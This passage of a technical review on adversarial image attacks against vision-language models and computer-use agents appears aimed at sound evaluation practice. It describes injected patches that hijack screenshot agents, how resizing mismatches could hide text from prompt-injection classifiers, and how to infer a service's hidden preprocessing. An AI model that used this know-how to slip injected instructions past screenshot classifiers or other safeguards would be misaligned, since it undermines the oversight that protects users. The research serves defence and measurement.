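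According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, classifiers automatically scan screenshots for prompt injection when Claude operates a computer. If they detect a possible attack, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic does not state the resolution of the screenshots the classifiers receive. If they receive a larger copy than the model does, text that appears only after shrinking, as in the Trail of Bits demonstrations, could be visible to the model but not to the classifiers. If they receive a smaller copy, such text could be visible to the classifiers but not to the model.

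The classifiers also make an ASR harder to interpret, since an attack on a service that uses them may fail because of the classifier, the model or the image processing. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn the classifiers off, so two applications that use the same model may have different protection.

### Inferring the hidden steps

Some undocumented processing can be detected from a model's answers. *Steal the Patch Size* uses the weakness described earlier, in which a model miscounts the cells of a coloured grid when the cell edges coincide with its patch borders. If a service keeps images near their original size, accuracy drops whenever the cell width is a multiple of the patch size, so the spacing between the drops equals the patch size.

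A service that resizes every image to one fixed size hides this pattern, because most cell widths no longer fall on whole patches. The researchers restored it by placing the grid on a larger blank canvas of constant size. With L for the width of the canvas, S for the size to which the service resizes it and P for the patch size, the drops occur every

$$T = \frac{PL}{S}$$

pixels of cell width. On GPT-4o, canvases of 448, 480, 512 and 544 pixels gave spacings of 14, 15, 16 and 17. Each one implies that S is 32 times P, which fits a 512-pixel input with 16-pixel patches but also a 448-pixel input with 14-pixel patches.

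Hu and colleagues tested the candidate sizes by resizing images to each one before uploading them. Resizing to the size the service already uses should change its answers least. In 1,200 comparisons between 512 and 448 pixels, only the 512-pixel version reproduced the original answer in 320 cases, and only the 448-pixel version did in 109. The other 771 were ties. A size of 512 also clearly beat 480 and 544.

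| Model | Inferred processing | Inferred patch size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | size depends on the image | 14 pixels |
| GPT-4.1 mini | size depends on the image | 16 pixels |
| GPT-4o | fixed 512×512 | 16 pixels |

The method gave the published patch sizes for two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Its results for Claude and GPT-4.1 mini also fit the companies' documentation. Anthropic counts one token per 28×28-pixel block and OpenAI one per 32×32, and the sides of these blocks are exactly twice as long as those of the inferred patches. This would be expected if both models merge 2×2 patches into one token, as Qwen models do.

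The result for GPT-4o is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's published rule, which does not enlarge small images. The spacing of 14 pixels on a 448-pixel canvas implies that the service stretched the canvas to 512 pixels. However, the researchers mostly used low detail, for which OpenAI gives GPT-4o's token cost but no pixel size, so the published rule may not apply. According to the researchers, high detail adds crops of the image to the low-detail input. GPT-4o would then receive a perturbation at two scales, and the 1365×768 in the table of file sizes would describe only the larger one.

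This approach assumes that the service does not crop images and treats width and height alike. If a service chooses among several scales or resizes at random, the test may not give a single answer, and the researchers recommend reporting that outcome instead of forcing an estimate. The full procedure took about 48,000 queries for each configuration, although they say a smaller run costing $10 to $50 can show the same pattern. The procedure does not identify the resizing kernel, but Trail of Bits showed that a product's answers can reveal it, because different kernels make different hidden pictures appear.

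The tests covered Claude 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released models with different image size rules, so the results may not apply to current models.

### Rejecting an oversized image

By default, Anthropic's API shrinks oversized images without notice. If a developer sets an image's "oversized_image" option to "error", the API instead rejects the request and reports the image's dimensions and the largest size that would fit. For a 1920×1080 image sent to a standard-tier model, that size is 1456×819. High-resolution models accept the same image without resizing it. If a request lists several models, the image has to fit the limits of all of them.

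The option is meant for applications that need exact click positions, but it is just as useful for measuring attacks. Setting it keeps a test from accidentally mixing resized and unresized images when someone switches models or image sources. Experimenters must then do any resizing in their own code, with a kernel they know. The token-counting service applies the same check to images embedded in the request, so experimenters can test a file's size without running the model.

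The option does not guarantee that the model receives the file's exact pixels, because padding, format conversion and orientation correction still take place. It also does not work on PDF files.

OpenAI's 30,000-patch limit has a similar effect on very large images, since GPT-6 Astra rejects them instead of shrinking them further. But the limit rarely matters, because 30,000 patches cover about 31 million pixels, more than three times as many as in a 4K screenshot.

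### From the screen to the model

In all the cases so far, somebody uploads the attacker's file. An agent that operates a computer instead takes a screenshot, sends it to a model, carries out the action the model returns, such as a click, and takes another screenshot. The attacker may control a picture on a web page or a desktop background, but never supplies the file that the model receives.

The agent application captures the screenshot, so its developer makes many of the choices that determine what the model receives. Anthropic rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use and browser-use tools, regardless of the option just described, so the developer has to shrink them first with whatever library and kernel the application uses. Two agents built on the same Claude model can therefore receive different pixels from the same screen. OpenAI recommends sending screenshots at original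 detail, and Google recommends its largest token budget for computer use.

Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that the older Claude 4.6 models silently downscale screenshots of 1920×1080 and above. The same guide notes that macOS often captures screenshots at twice the resolution of the screen coordinates, so an application has to halve the screenshot's width and height to make the two match.

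Halving a screenshot from a high-density screen can weaken fine patterns. On such a screen, the browser typically enlarges an ordinary web picture to twice its width and height, and the application then shrinks it again. The perturbation survives intact only if the shrinking exactly reverses the enlargement.

*MIRAGE* (2026) attacks web agents through a patch such as an advertisement. It reports that the attack's success dropped when the agent used a different resolution from the one the attacker had planned for. It proposes random resizing and cropping during optimization, a form of expectation over transformation.

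### Patches placed in a screenshot

Aichberger and colleagues studied patches of about 1,000×1,000 pixels in screenshots of 3239×2159 pixels, roughly a seventh of the screen. One patch was in the desktop background and another was in a picture posted on the social media site Bluesky. Each colour value could change by up to 25 levels, but in the desktop background they reduced this limit towards the patch's corners, so the limit averaged about 3 levels.

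Their agent runs a screen parser, a program that finds buttons and text, draws numbered boxes around them and lists them for the model. The parser gives no usable gradient, so the researchers ran it once, placed the patch where it had drawn no boxes and optimized the annotated screenshot. They checked periodically whether the perturbation caused the parser to draw a box inside the patch, and it never did.

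The method rounds to whole levels after every step, so a change of less than half a level is lost and cannot build up. The straight-through estimator instead keeps the fractional value between steps. The optimizer used a learning rate of 0.01, which would allow steps of about 2.5 levels if it worked on a scale from 0 to 1.

An attack counted as successful only if the model's output matched a complete target program of 33 or 52 tokens. The researchers stopped optimizing once every target token had a probability above 99%. If each token's probability were exactly 99%, sampling from the model would produce the full 33-token program 72% of the time and the 52-token program 59% of the time. The measured success rates on the training examples were 90% to 93%, so most tokens must have been well above the threshold.

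Patches optimized for a single screenshot had failed on all others, so the researchers optimized each patch on 12 prompts and 12 screenshots at once. This took 20,000 to 28,000 steps, compared with 600 to 3,000 for one prompt and one screenshot. The table shows the range of results across the two target programs and, where they tested both, the two locations. With greedy decoding, the model always picks its most probable token.

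| What was new at test time | ASR, greedy decoding | ASR, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 90–93% |
| Prompts and screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| Prompts, screenshots and parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Prompt, after several agent steps | 61–100% | 69–72% |
| Prompt and screenshots, after several agent steps | 42–67% | 38–45% |

The patches generalized well to new prompts and new arrangements of the screen. A new parser, which changed the boxes and the text list, roughly halved the success rate in most cases. The patch trained on three Llama models took about 74,000 steps and had a success rate of zero on the fourth model in every condition.

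These tests used a single screenshot resolution and did not vary the image processing. In the experiment with several agent steps, the researchers added the patch to the screenshot after the agent had reached the website, so the picture was never uploaded. Aichberger and colleagues list recompression, blur and random cropping as possible partial defences but did not test them. A social media site may well compress an uploaded picture, and the JPEG results on click attacks suggest that this could remove much of the patch's effect. The experiments therefore show that the patches can hijack an agent when they reach the screenshot intact, but they did not measure how often a posted picture would do so.

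### A colour profile between the page and the screenshot

Wang and colleagues examined a step that most attacks on screenshots do not account for, the conversion of a web page's colours for a particular monitor. The computer does this using the monitor's colour profile, a file that describes how the monitor reproduces colours. In the set-up they studied, the screenshot contains the converted values, so two people who open the same page on different monitors can get screenshots with different pixels.

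Write M for the conversion, I for the original pixels of the page and δ for the perturbation. An attacker who designs δ on the screenshot expects the model to receive M(I) + δ. If the attacker instead adds δ to the page, the model receives

$$M(I+\delta) \approx M(I) + J\delta$$

where J describes how the conversion scales and mixes the red, green and blue changes at each pixel. The screenshot then rounds the result to whole levels.

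EnvInjection, the attack by Wang and colleagues, accounts for this by training a neural network to imitate the conversion for each monitor, using 16,240 pairs of images. The attack passes gradients through this network and through a differentiable resize. The final test uses the real conversion, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact target action, usually a click at a specific coordinate. The table shows the average ASR over ten sets of web pages, with changes of at most 16 levels.

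| Model | EnvInjection | Perturbation designed on the screenshot, then placed in the page | Best pop-up with written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 97.5% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Phi-4 | 96.3% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 97.2% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 97.2% | 0% | 6.2% |

The zeros are surprising because colour conversion usually does not erase a perturbation. For example, suppose a page in sRGB, the web's standard colour space, is shown on a screen that uses Display P3, a wider colour space common on Apple devices. Near mid-grey, a change of +8 levels in red and −8 in green becomes about +5.2 in red, −7.5 in green and −0.4 in blue, so most of the perturbation remains. The attack probably failed because it worked only for a narrow range of pixel values, much as a 10% change in brightness and contrast made some attacks on Qwen-VL fail. The strict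 measure also contributes to the zeros, because it counts a click one pixel away from the target as a failure.

Wang and colleagues do not report how often the screenshot-based perturbations worked on the screenshots they were designed for, so the survival rate cannot be calculated, and some of the failure could come from a weak attack. They cite the patches by Aichberger and colleagues among the screenshot-based attacks, but the zeros do not show that those patches would fail in Aichberger and colleagues' own test environment, where the colour conversion may be different or absent.

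EnvInjection also depends on knowing the monitor. The main results use one 27-inch LG monitor. Wang and colleagues tried up to five monitors, three real and two simulated from published colour profiles, and the ASR fell slightly as they added more. Some agents run on a virtual display with no physical monitor, as in Anthropic's reference set-up, so an attack tuned to a particular monitor may not match their screenshots.

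Each perturbation was built for one page, one prompt and one target action. The ASR was between 87% and 96% when another model reworded the prompts. The attacker needs control of the web page and a copy of the model's weights. The researchers did not test closed commercial models.

### How much of the chain a test runs

Results on screenshot agents also depend on which image-processing steps an experiment includes. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tests an attack on computer-use agents that changes pixel values by at most 8 levels. Its tests start from saved 8-bit PNG files, so the reported success rates already include the effect of rounding. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the success rate was 22.6%, which rose to 41.3% when the attack was optimized with compression included. For an agent whose application compresses its screenshots, the 22.6% figure therefore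 underestimates what an attacker who prepares for compression could achieve.

*AgentHijack* (2026) scores attacks in stages. The model must first generate the attacker's text, then the agent's software must parse it into a valid action, and finally the computer must reach the state the attacker wanted, such as a changed configuration file. Only the last stage counts as end-to-end success. Aichberger and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report matches in the model's output, so their ASRs correspond to the first stage and are not directly comparable with an end-to-end rate.

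Attack success also depends on which output the attacker optimizes. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) compared two targets for one web agent. Optimizing the agent's full raw output, which averaged 59 tokens, gave an ASR of 74.5% after 1,500 rounds. Optimizing only the part that determines the executed action, about 16 tokens, gave 90.0% after 500 rounds. In the same study, the average ASR across five models rose from 73.2% at a perturbation limit of 8 levels to 93.8% at 16 and 98.9% at 32. The other experiments on agents used limits from 8 to 25 levels, so differences between their reported ASRs may be due as much to the size of the perturbation as to the agents.

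## How to build the processing steps into an evaluation

The experiments on screenshot agents measured attack success at different points between the pixel values the attacker computed and the computer's final action, so their results are hard to compare. An evaluation can avoid this by running the same inputs through the processing steps in order and reporting how many attacks still work after each step.

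### Survival rate and destruction rate

To calculate a survival rate, let a be 1 for attack i if it succeeds before a processing step and 0 if it fails, and let b record the same thing after the step. The survival rate is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

The idea comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, who measured the opposite quantity. They printed attacked photographs, photographed the printouts with a phone and counted how many attacks no longer fooled an image classifier. Their destruction rate is

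$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(X^k)\,\overline{C}(X^k_{adv})\,C(T(X^k_{adv}))}{\sum_k C(X^k)\,\overline{C}(X^k_{adv})}$$

Here C is 1 if the classifier labels an image correctly and 0 otherwise, C̄ = 1 − C, and T is the processing step. The formula includes only images that the classifier labels correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked, so an image it always gets wrong does not count as a successful attack. If both measures use this definition of success, S = 1 − d.

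Survival rate alone does not give the attack success rate (ASR) after a step, because the step can also turn failures into successes. If A is the ASR before the step and G is the share of failed attacks that succeed after it, then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{after}} = S\cdot A + G\,(1-A)$$

Both terms mattered in the 2016 experiment. For the one-step attack FGSM at a limit of 16 levels, photographing the printouts destroyed 12.5% of the successful attacks, but the classifier's accuracy on attacked images barely moved, from 36.3% to 36.4%, so new errors must have roughly offset the destroyed attacks. Photographing also cut its accuracy on clean images from 85.3% to 79.8%.

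The choice of attacks to test affects the result too. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the experiment using only images on which the attack had made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence. The destruction rate fell to 5.1% for FGSM at 16 levels, but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for a repeated-step attack at the same limit. They suggest that repeated-step attacks reach high confidence by relying on exact pixel values, which a photograph does not preserve. Keeping only the attacks that look strongest in memory may therefore select fragile ones.

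### What each result supports

An evaluation should report the tensor-level, file-level and deployed ASR separately, because each supports a different claim.

| Result | What the tester runs | Claim that a high ASR supports | What a low ASR leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor-level | the model on the optimized array | some array close to the clean input makes this model misbehave | whether a better attack would work |
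| File-level | the saved file, through the model's own processing software | some file makes this model misbehave with this software | whether the processing or the model stopped the attack |
| Deployed | the file, through the real service | the service was vulnerable on that date with those settings | whether the processing, a safety filter, the model or poor transfer stopped the attack |

The threat model, meaning what the attacker knows and controls, determines which result a paper needs. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who optimizes an image on public models and can then only submit it, with the user's ordinary prompt, to a model whose weights and settings are hidden. That attacker cannot pass an array to the model, so a tensor-level attack success rate (ASR) would not measure that threat.

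When Ran and Zhao optimized their attack on click coordinates, they gave the model the target answer so they could compute gradients for each digit. To measure success, they saved the altered screenshot, ran the model on it without the answer, and checked only where the click landed. This caught attacks that looked successful during optimization but failed when the model had to generate its own answer.

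### Running the steps in order

Evaluators should first save the attacked image in the format an attacker would use, then reload it and run the model on the reloaded file. They should also measure the perturbation's size on that file.

Next, pass the clean file and the attacked file through the model's real processing software and compare the outputs with the arrays used in the optimization. If the arrays differ in shape, the attack was built for the wrong input size. Otherwise, let δ be the change the attacker optimized and D the difference between the two processed files. The share of the attacker's pattern that arrives is

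$$r = \frac{\langle D,\delta\rangle}{\langle \delta,\delta\rangle}$$

where the brackets multiply matching values and add up the products. An r of 1 means that the pattern arrived at full strength, and an r of 0 means that the processing erased it. The remainder, D − rδ, is error that the processing added. If an 8-level pattern goes through rounding alone, r should be close to 1 and the typical remainder about 0.29 levels, or 4% of the pattern.

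The value of r helps explain a drop in ASR. If r is near zero, the attack never reached the model. If r is near 1 and the remainder is small, the attack probably depended on exact pixel values. If the processed arrays are identical to the optimized ones, the cause lies outside the image processing, perhaps in the prompt format, the random sampling of answers or the judge.

The evaluator then adds the remaining steps one at a time, in the order the real pipeline applies them, and records the ASR after each. The measured effect of each step depends on this order. If resizing and JPEG compression would each destroy an attack, the one that runs first appears to cause the whole drop in ASR and the other seems harmless. Running each step alone on the saved PNG shows whether this has happened.

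Every condition needs a clean control, which is the unaltered image put through the same steps. Kurakin and colleagues tested an attack that pushed each image towards the class the model considered least likely, with pixel changes limited to 4 levels. The classifier got 90.2% of the attacked images wrong in memory. On photographs of printouts, it got 24.2% of the attacked images and 23.2% of the clean ones wrong, a difference of one percentage point. Without the clean photographs, the 24.2% would have looked like a partial success for the attack.

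The clean control should use exactly the same inputs as the ASR. Ran and Zhao measured clean accuracy on all 1,272 tasks in their benchmark, but OS-Atlas's untargeted ASR covers only the 1,071 tasks it had solved with the original screenshot. Their JPEG results therefore give only a minimum for the share of tasks that compression alone broke.

A processing step can also weaken an attack while making the model less accurate. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) altered AI-generated pictures so that detectors would take them for real photographs, then applied the same JPEG compression and blur to clean and attacked pictures. Compression made the detectors worse on clean pictures. On attacked pictures, JPEG at quality 90 made the detectors slightly better, because it damaged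 the perturbation, but stronger compression cancelled the benefit. Including clean pictures made it possible to separate the damage to the detectors from the damage to the attack.

Another control is random noise of the same size as the attack, which tests whether the attack's pattern matters or whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Noise drawn within the attack's limit can still be smaller than the attack. Ran and Zhao drew noise uniformly from the attack's allowed range, up to 16 levels in either direction. This noise has a root-mean-square size of 16/√3, or about 9.2 levels, whereas an attack that moves most values to the limit has a size close to 16. Shuffling the attack's changes among the pixels gives noise of exactly the same size, apart from a few values that would fall outside the range from 0 to 255.

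Finally, the evaluation should compare conditions on the same prompts and images, with the same judge, and report an uncertainty interval for each attack success rate (ASR) and each difference. If a processing step lowers the ASR sharply, the evaluator should include that step when optimizing the attack and repeat the test.

### An example with 100 prompts

Suppose an experimenter tests one attack image on a VLM with 100 harmful prompts. The attack succeeds on 92 prompts when the model receives the image as the original array in memory, 90 when it is loaded from a PNG and 6 after JPEG compression. These numbers are invented, but *Seeing No Evil* reported a similarly large drop for Qwen-VL.

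The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a share, and it works well even when the share is close to 0 or 1. With k successes in n trials, p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 6 successes in 100, the centre is 0.0792/1.0384 = 7.6% and the half-width is 4.8 points, so the interval runs from about 2.8% to 12.5%. The table adds invented results for the two controls.

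| Condition | Successes in 100 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, array in memory | 92 | 85.0–95.9% |
| Attack, PNG | 90 | 82.6–94.5% |
| Attack, JPEG | 6 | 2.8–12.5% |
| Clean photograph, JPEG | 5 | 2.2–11.2% |
| Random noise of equal size, JPEG | 4 | 1.6–9.8% |

A comparison between two conditions should use the individual prompts. Suppose that saving as PNG lost 3 of the 92 successes and gained 1 new one. The survival rate is then 89/92, or 96.7%. With b prompts lost and c gained, the difference in ASR is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

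$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives a loss of 2 points, with an interval from about −2 to 6. Ignoring the pairing would double the interval's width, to about −6 to 10. If rounding made no difference, the four changed prompts would split three to one or more unevenly 62.5% of the time. The experiment therefore does not establish that saving as PNG weakened the attack, but it does show that any loss was probably small.

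JPEG clearly reduced the attack's success. If 5 of the 6 remaining successes were among the 90 from the PNG, the survival rate is 5.6% and the loss is 84 percentage points, with an interval from about 76 to 92. The 6% success rate is weak evidence that the attack has any effect after JPEG, since the clean photographs produced 5 unsafe answers. If they had produced none, the evidence would be stronger, because a split of six to none would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

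The experimenter can conclude that this image works from a PNG file on this model with this software, and rarely if ever works after this JPEG setting. The results do not show that the model resists attack images sent as JPEG, because nobody has yet optimized an attack for JPEG. If a version of the attack optimized with JPEG compression included succeeded on 55 prompts, the 6% success rate would apply only to attackers who ignore compression. The experimenter also cannot infer from these results how well the attack would work with other JPEG settings or on a commercial service.

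These intervals account only for the choice of prompts, because the experiment used a single image. A second image from the same method might survive JPEG far better or worse. Using more images helps, but results from the same image tend to agree, so they provide less information than independent trials. With m prompts per image and a correlation ρ between results from the same image, the effective number of trials is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. At a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 trials from ten images with 100 prompts each would be equivalent to about 48 independent trials. Experimenters who want to generalize about a method should therefore optimize many images and treat each image as one unit when they calculate the interval.

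### Two opposite errors

Researchers can overstate a threat by assuming that a tensor-level success carries over to a deployed product. In the example, an experimenter who stopped at 92% would expect the attack to work through a website that compresses uploads, where it succeeds no more often than chance. The same error distorts comparisons between models. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that many earlier papers, when testing attacks built on one image classifier against another, had fed the attacked images directly into the second model or only resized them to its input size, omitting its usual crop. When the benchmark restored each model's default processing, the models appeared less vulnerable.

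The opposite error is to treat the failure of an attack that ignores the pipeline as evidence of robustness. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) used the destruction rate to show that most attacks stopped working when the camera's distance from the printed picture changed. The result was sound for attacks that ignored distance. But in the same year, Athalye and colleagues optimized over a range of viewpoints and produced a turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle.

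Defences based on preprocessing went through a similar cycle. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) reviews several, including random resizing and JPEG compression, and notes that attackers broke most of them by approximating the processing step's gradients. The robot-arm experiments in DRIFT fit this pattern, since including JPEG in the optimization recovered part of the lost ASR.

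This error could easily arise with VLMs, as an unexplained result in Liu and Lao's experiments shows. Their attack images changed nearly every answer from the other models they tested, but none of 2,205 answers from BLIP-2, an older open VLM, even when the optimization included BLIP-2. Liu and Lao list three possible causes rather than concluding that BLIP-2 is robust: their method for transferring the attack onto ordinary photographs may have lost the signal, shrinking the images from 448 to 224 pixels before BLIP-2 condenses them further may have removed it, or the other models may have dominated the optimization. Comparing the processed arrays would show how much of the perturbation survives the shrinking. An attack optimized on BLIP-2 alone, at its real input size, would test the remaining explanations.

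An experimenter who doesn't know the pipeline can still avoid the second error by optimizing the attack for a range of plausible steps. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) compared standard attacks on face recognition with versions that included varied preprocessing. The versions with varied preprocessing transferred better to systems that used a different face detector, with perturbations of almost the same size. They did slightly worse when the standard attack already matched the target's preprocessing, but not by enough to lower the ASR. Even optimizing for random noise can help. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), images optimized this way also had lower destruction rates under other image transformations.

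### How much query-based attacks lose by ignoring preprocessing

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) gives the clearest measurements of both the loss and the recovery. It studies attackers who can only submit images to a classifier and read the label it returns. Such an attacker finds an image on the border between two labels and moves along that border towards the original picture, using many slightly different queries to work out the direction.

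Preprocessing wastes many of these queries, because the attacker learns nothing from comparing two images that become identical after resizing or rounding. Part of the perturbation may also have no effect, for example if it falls in a border that is cropped off. When the software cropped images from 256 to 224 pixels per side, attacks that ignored the crop needed perturbations 8% to 16% larger. This is close to the 14% expected if the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over the whole image.

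Sitawarin and colleagues developed attacks that account for preprocessing in two ways. For cropping and resizing, the attack searches among images that already have the model's input size, so every query counts. It then calculates the smallest change to the original photograph that produces the same small image. For a resize with weight matrix M, that photograph is

$$x_o^{adv} = x_o + M^{+}\left(x_m^{adv}-x_m\right)$$

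where x with subscript o is the photograph, x with subscript m is its resized version, and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest solution when there are many. For steps such as rounding and JPEG, the attack stays in the original image but favours query directions that survive the step.

The table shows the average Euclidean distance between the original and attacked images for a ResNet-18 classifier, so smaller numbers mean a stronger attack. HopSkipJump is untargeted and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while QEBA is targeted and has to produce a particular label.

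| Step before the classifier | Untargeted, ignores the step | Untargeted, accounts for it | Targeted, ignores the step | Targeted, accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 19.1 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resize, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 90.5 | 19.4 |
| Bilinear resize, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 90.3 | 30.0 |
| Rounding to 16 values per colour | 9.7 | 3.1 | 56.4 | 28.8 |
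| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 52.7 | 21.0 |
| Neural codec (Hyperprior) | 25.1 | 15.8 | 78.6 | 75.8 |

A single preprocessing step could make attacks up to seven times less effective by this measure. With cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, attacks that accounted for the step recovered nearly all of their lost strength. With bilinear resizing, they still needed changes about 1.6 times larger than with no preprocessing. Some of that gap is unavoidable because, when each resized pixel blends up to four source pixels, the attacker has to alter all of them, which can up to double the Euclidean distance.

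When images were JPEG-compressed before reaching the classifier, the untargeted attack that accounted for compression needed less than half the change it needed without preprocessing. This may be because JPEG rounding can enlarge a change that crosses a rounding boundary. The neural codec protected the classifier much better, at least against the targeted attack, where accounting for the codec restored almost none of the attack's success. As in the experiments with neural audio codecs, that may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

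Extra queries did not make up for ignoring preprocessing. Distances levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and even the least efficient attack that accounted for preprocessing beat every attack that did not. The scaling-aware method from *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* fell between the two groups, with a distance of 32.2 in the targeted test with nearest-neighbour resizing.

Keeping the preprocessing secret offered little protection. Sitawarin and colleagues submitted test images to classifiers hosted on Hugging Face and identified a typical resizing method in about 49 queries, a JPEG quality setting in 70 and an arbitrary resize in 632. Commercial chat models may be harder to probe, since the full procedure in *Steal the Patch Size* took far more queries.

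These results concern query-based attacks on image classifiers, so the ratios do not carry over to gradient-based attacks on VLMs. They do support the rule that a ranking of attacks means little until all of them account for the same pipeline.

### When the tensor is the right input

Some researchers may object that tensor-level tests are the right way to measure the worst case for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can skip its processing software and pass it any array, so a test that starts from a JPEG file would underestimate what that person can do. Tensor-level tests are also easier to reproduce because they don't depend on the version of an image library.

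The objection holds when the attacker runs the model, but public weights alone don't mean that the attacker does. An agent built on an open model runs on the victim's computer, and the attacker may control only a picture on a web page. The attacker can use the weights to compute gradients, but the picture still passes through the victim's browser, screenshot software and resizing step. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) separates attackers who can change the classifier's input from those who can change only the input to preprocessing, and considers the second kind more realistic. Demchenko and colleagues give their attacker full access to the model behind the detector, but still test compression and blur because pictures change when people upload them.

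Someone who controls the array can usually retrain the model too, so an adversarial image is only one way to get forbidden answers from a model on their own machine, and it may not be the easiest. Tensor-level ASR is still useful for studying how the encoder and language model respond to small changes.

A tensor-level test can be treated as the worst case if every array that a file can produce lies within the tensor attacker's size limit, because the best possible tensor attack is then at least as strong as the best possible file attack. Resizing can break this condition. A resized value changes by at most the file's limit times the sum of the absolute weights in the kernel. That sum is 1 for box and bilinear kernels, but it can exceed 1 for bicubic kernels because some of their weights are negative. For an antialiased bicubic reduction to half size, it is 1.19 in each direction, or about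 1.41 over both. A change of 8 levels in the file can therefore reach about 11 levels at the encoder, which a tensor test limited to 8 levels would not cover. Even when the condition holds, a measured ASR comes from one particular attack, so it may be well below the ASR of the best possible attack.

The threat model has to specify who supplies the array. If the user runs the model and can pass it any array, a tensor-level attack success rate is justified. If the attacker has the weights but the victim's software processes the attacker's PNG, the evaluation requires a file-level rate, even though the model is the same.

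### What recent papers report

Many researchers now acknowledge that processing weakens pixel attacks. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) warns that routine, often overlooked steps, especially image compression, can greatly weaken attacks made without access to a model's weights. *StructBreak* (2026), which bypasses safety training with complex diagrams instead of small perturbations, lists sensitivity to compression as a known weakness of pixel attacks. But it attributes the declining success of images that spell out harmful requests to better text recognition in newer models and defences aimed at such images.

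Some published evaluations of multimodal models report ASRs without specifying whether the input was an array or a file, as Rahmatullaev and colleagues did for their universal images. More thorough evaluations, such as Ran and Zhao's, start from saved files and add compression. Ran and Zhao tested Gaussian blur as well as JPEG, and reported clean accuracy for both. Blur cut the untargeted ASR to 20.9% on OS-Atlas and 13.1% on UGround, about as low as JPEG did.

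Benchmarks tend to group attacks by what the attacker knows about the model. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a collection of attacks and defences for multimodal models, separates white-box attacks, which use the model's architecture or gradients, from black-box attacks, which do not. A white-box attacker could still supply either an array or a file, so a benchmark also needs to specify the input. The 2023 transfer benchmark did this by adopting each classifier's default processing. For its own attacks, it resized images to the default size of the model used to build the attack and left out the crop, because an attacker would not know the target's pipeline.

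Publishing the attacked files lets others test processing steps that the original evaluation left out. Liu and Lao released 147 attacked photographs, the models' answers, and every judgement by the language model that scored those answers. Anyone can recompute the scores without paying for new judgements, or pass the photographs through a different resize or codec. If a paper releases only its code, readers have to regenerate the images, possibly with different library versions.

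### Reporting checklist

Each ASR should come with the following details, along with a statement of whether it is a tensor-level, file-level or deployed result.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Library and version | the software that decodes, resizes and normalizes the input, such as Pillow or torchvision, and the version of the model's processor |
| Kernel | the resizing method, whether antialiasing was on, and the number of resizes; for sound, the resampling filter |
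| Input size | the dimensions of the saved file and of the array the model received; for sound, the sampling rate and number of channels |
| File format and quality | PNG, or JPEG with its quality setting and chroma subsampling; for sound, the codec and bitrate |
| Provider settings | the exact model name, detail or resolution setting, handling of oversized images, and any safety filter or noise reduction |
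| Date | the day or days on which the tests ran, and the date of any provider documentation used |
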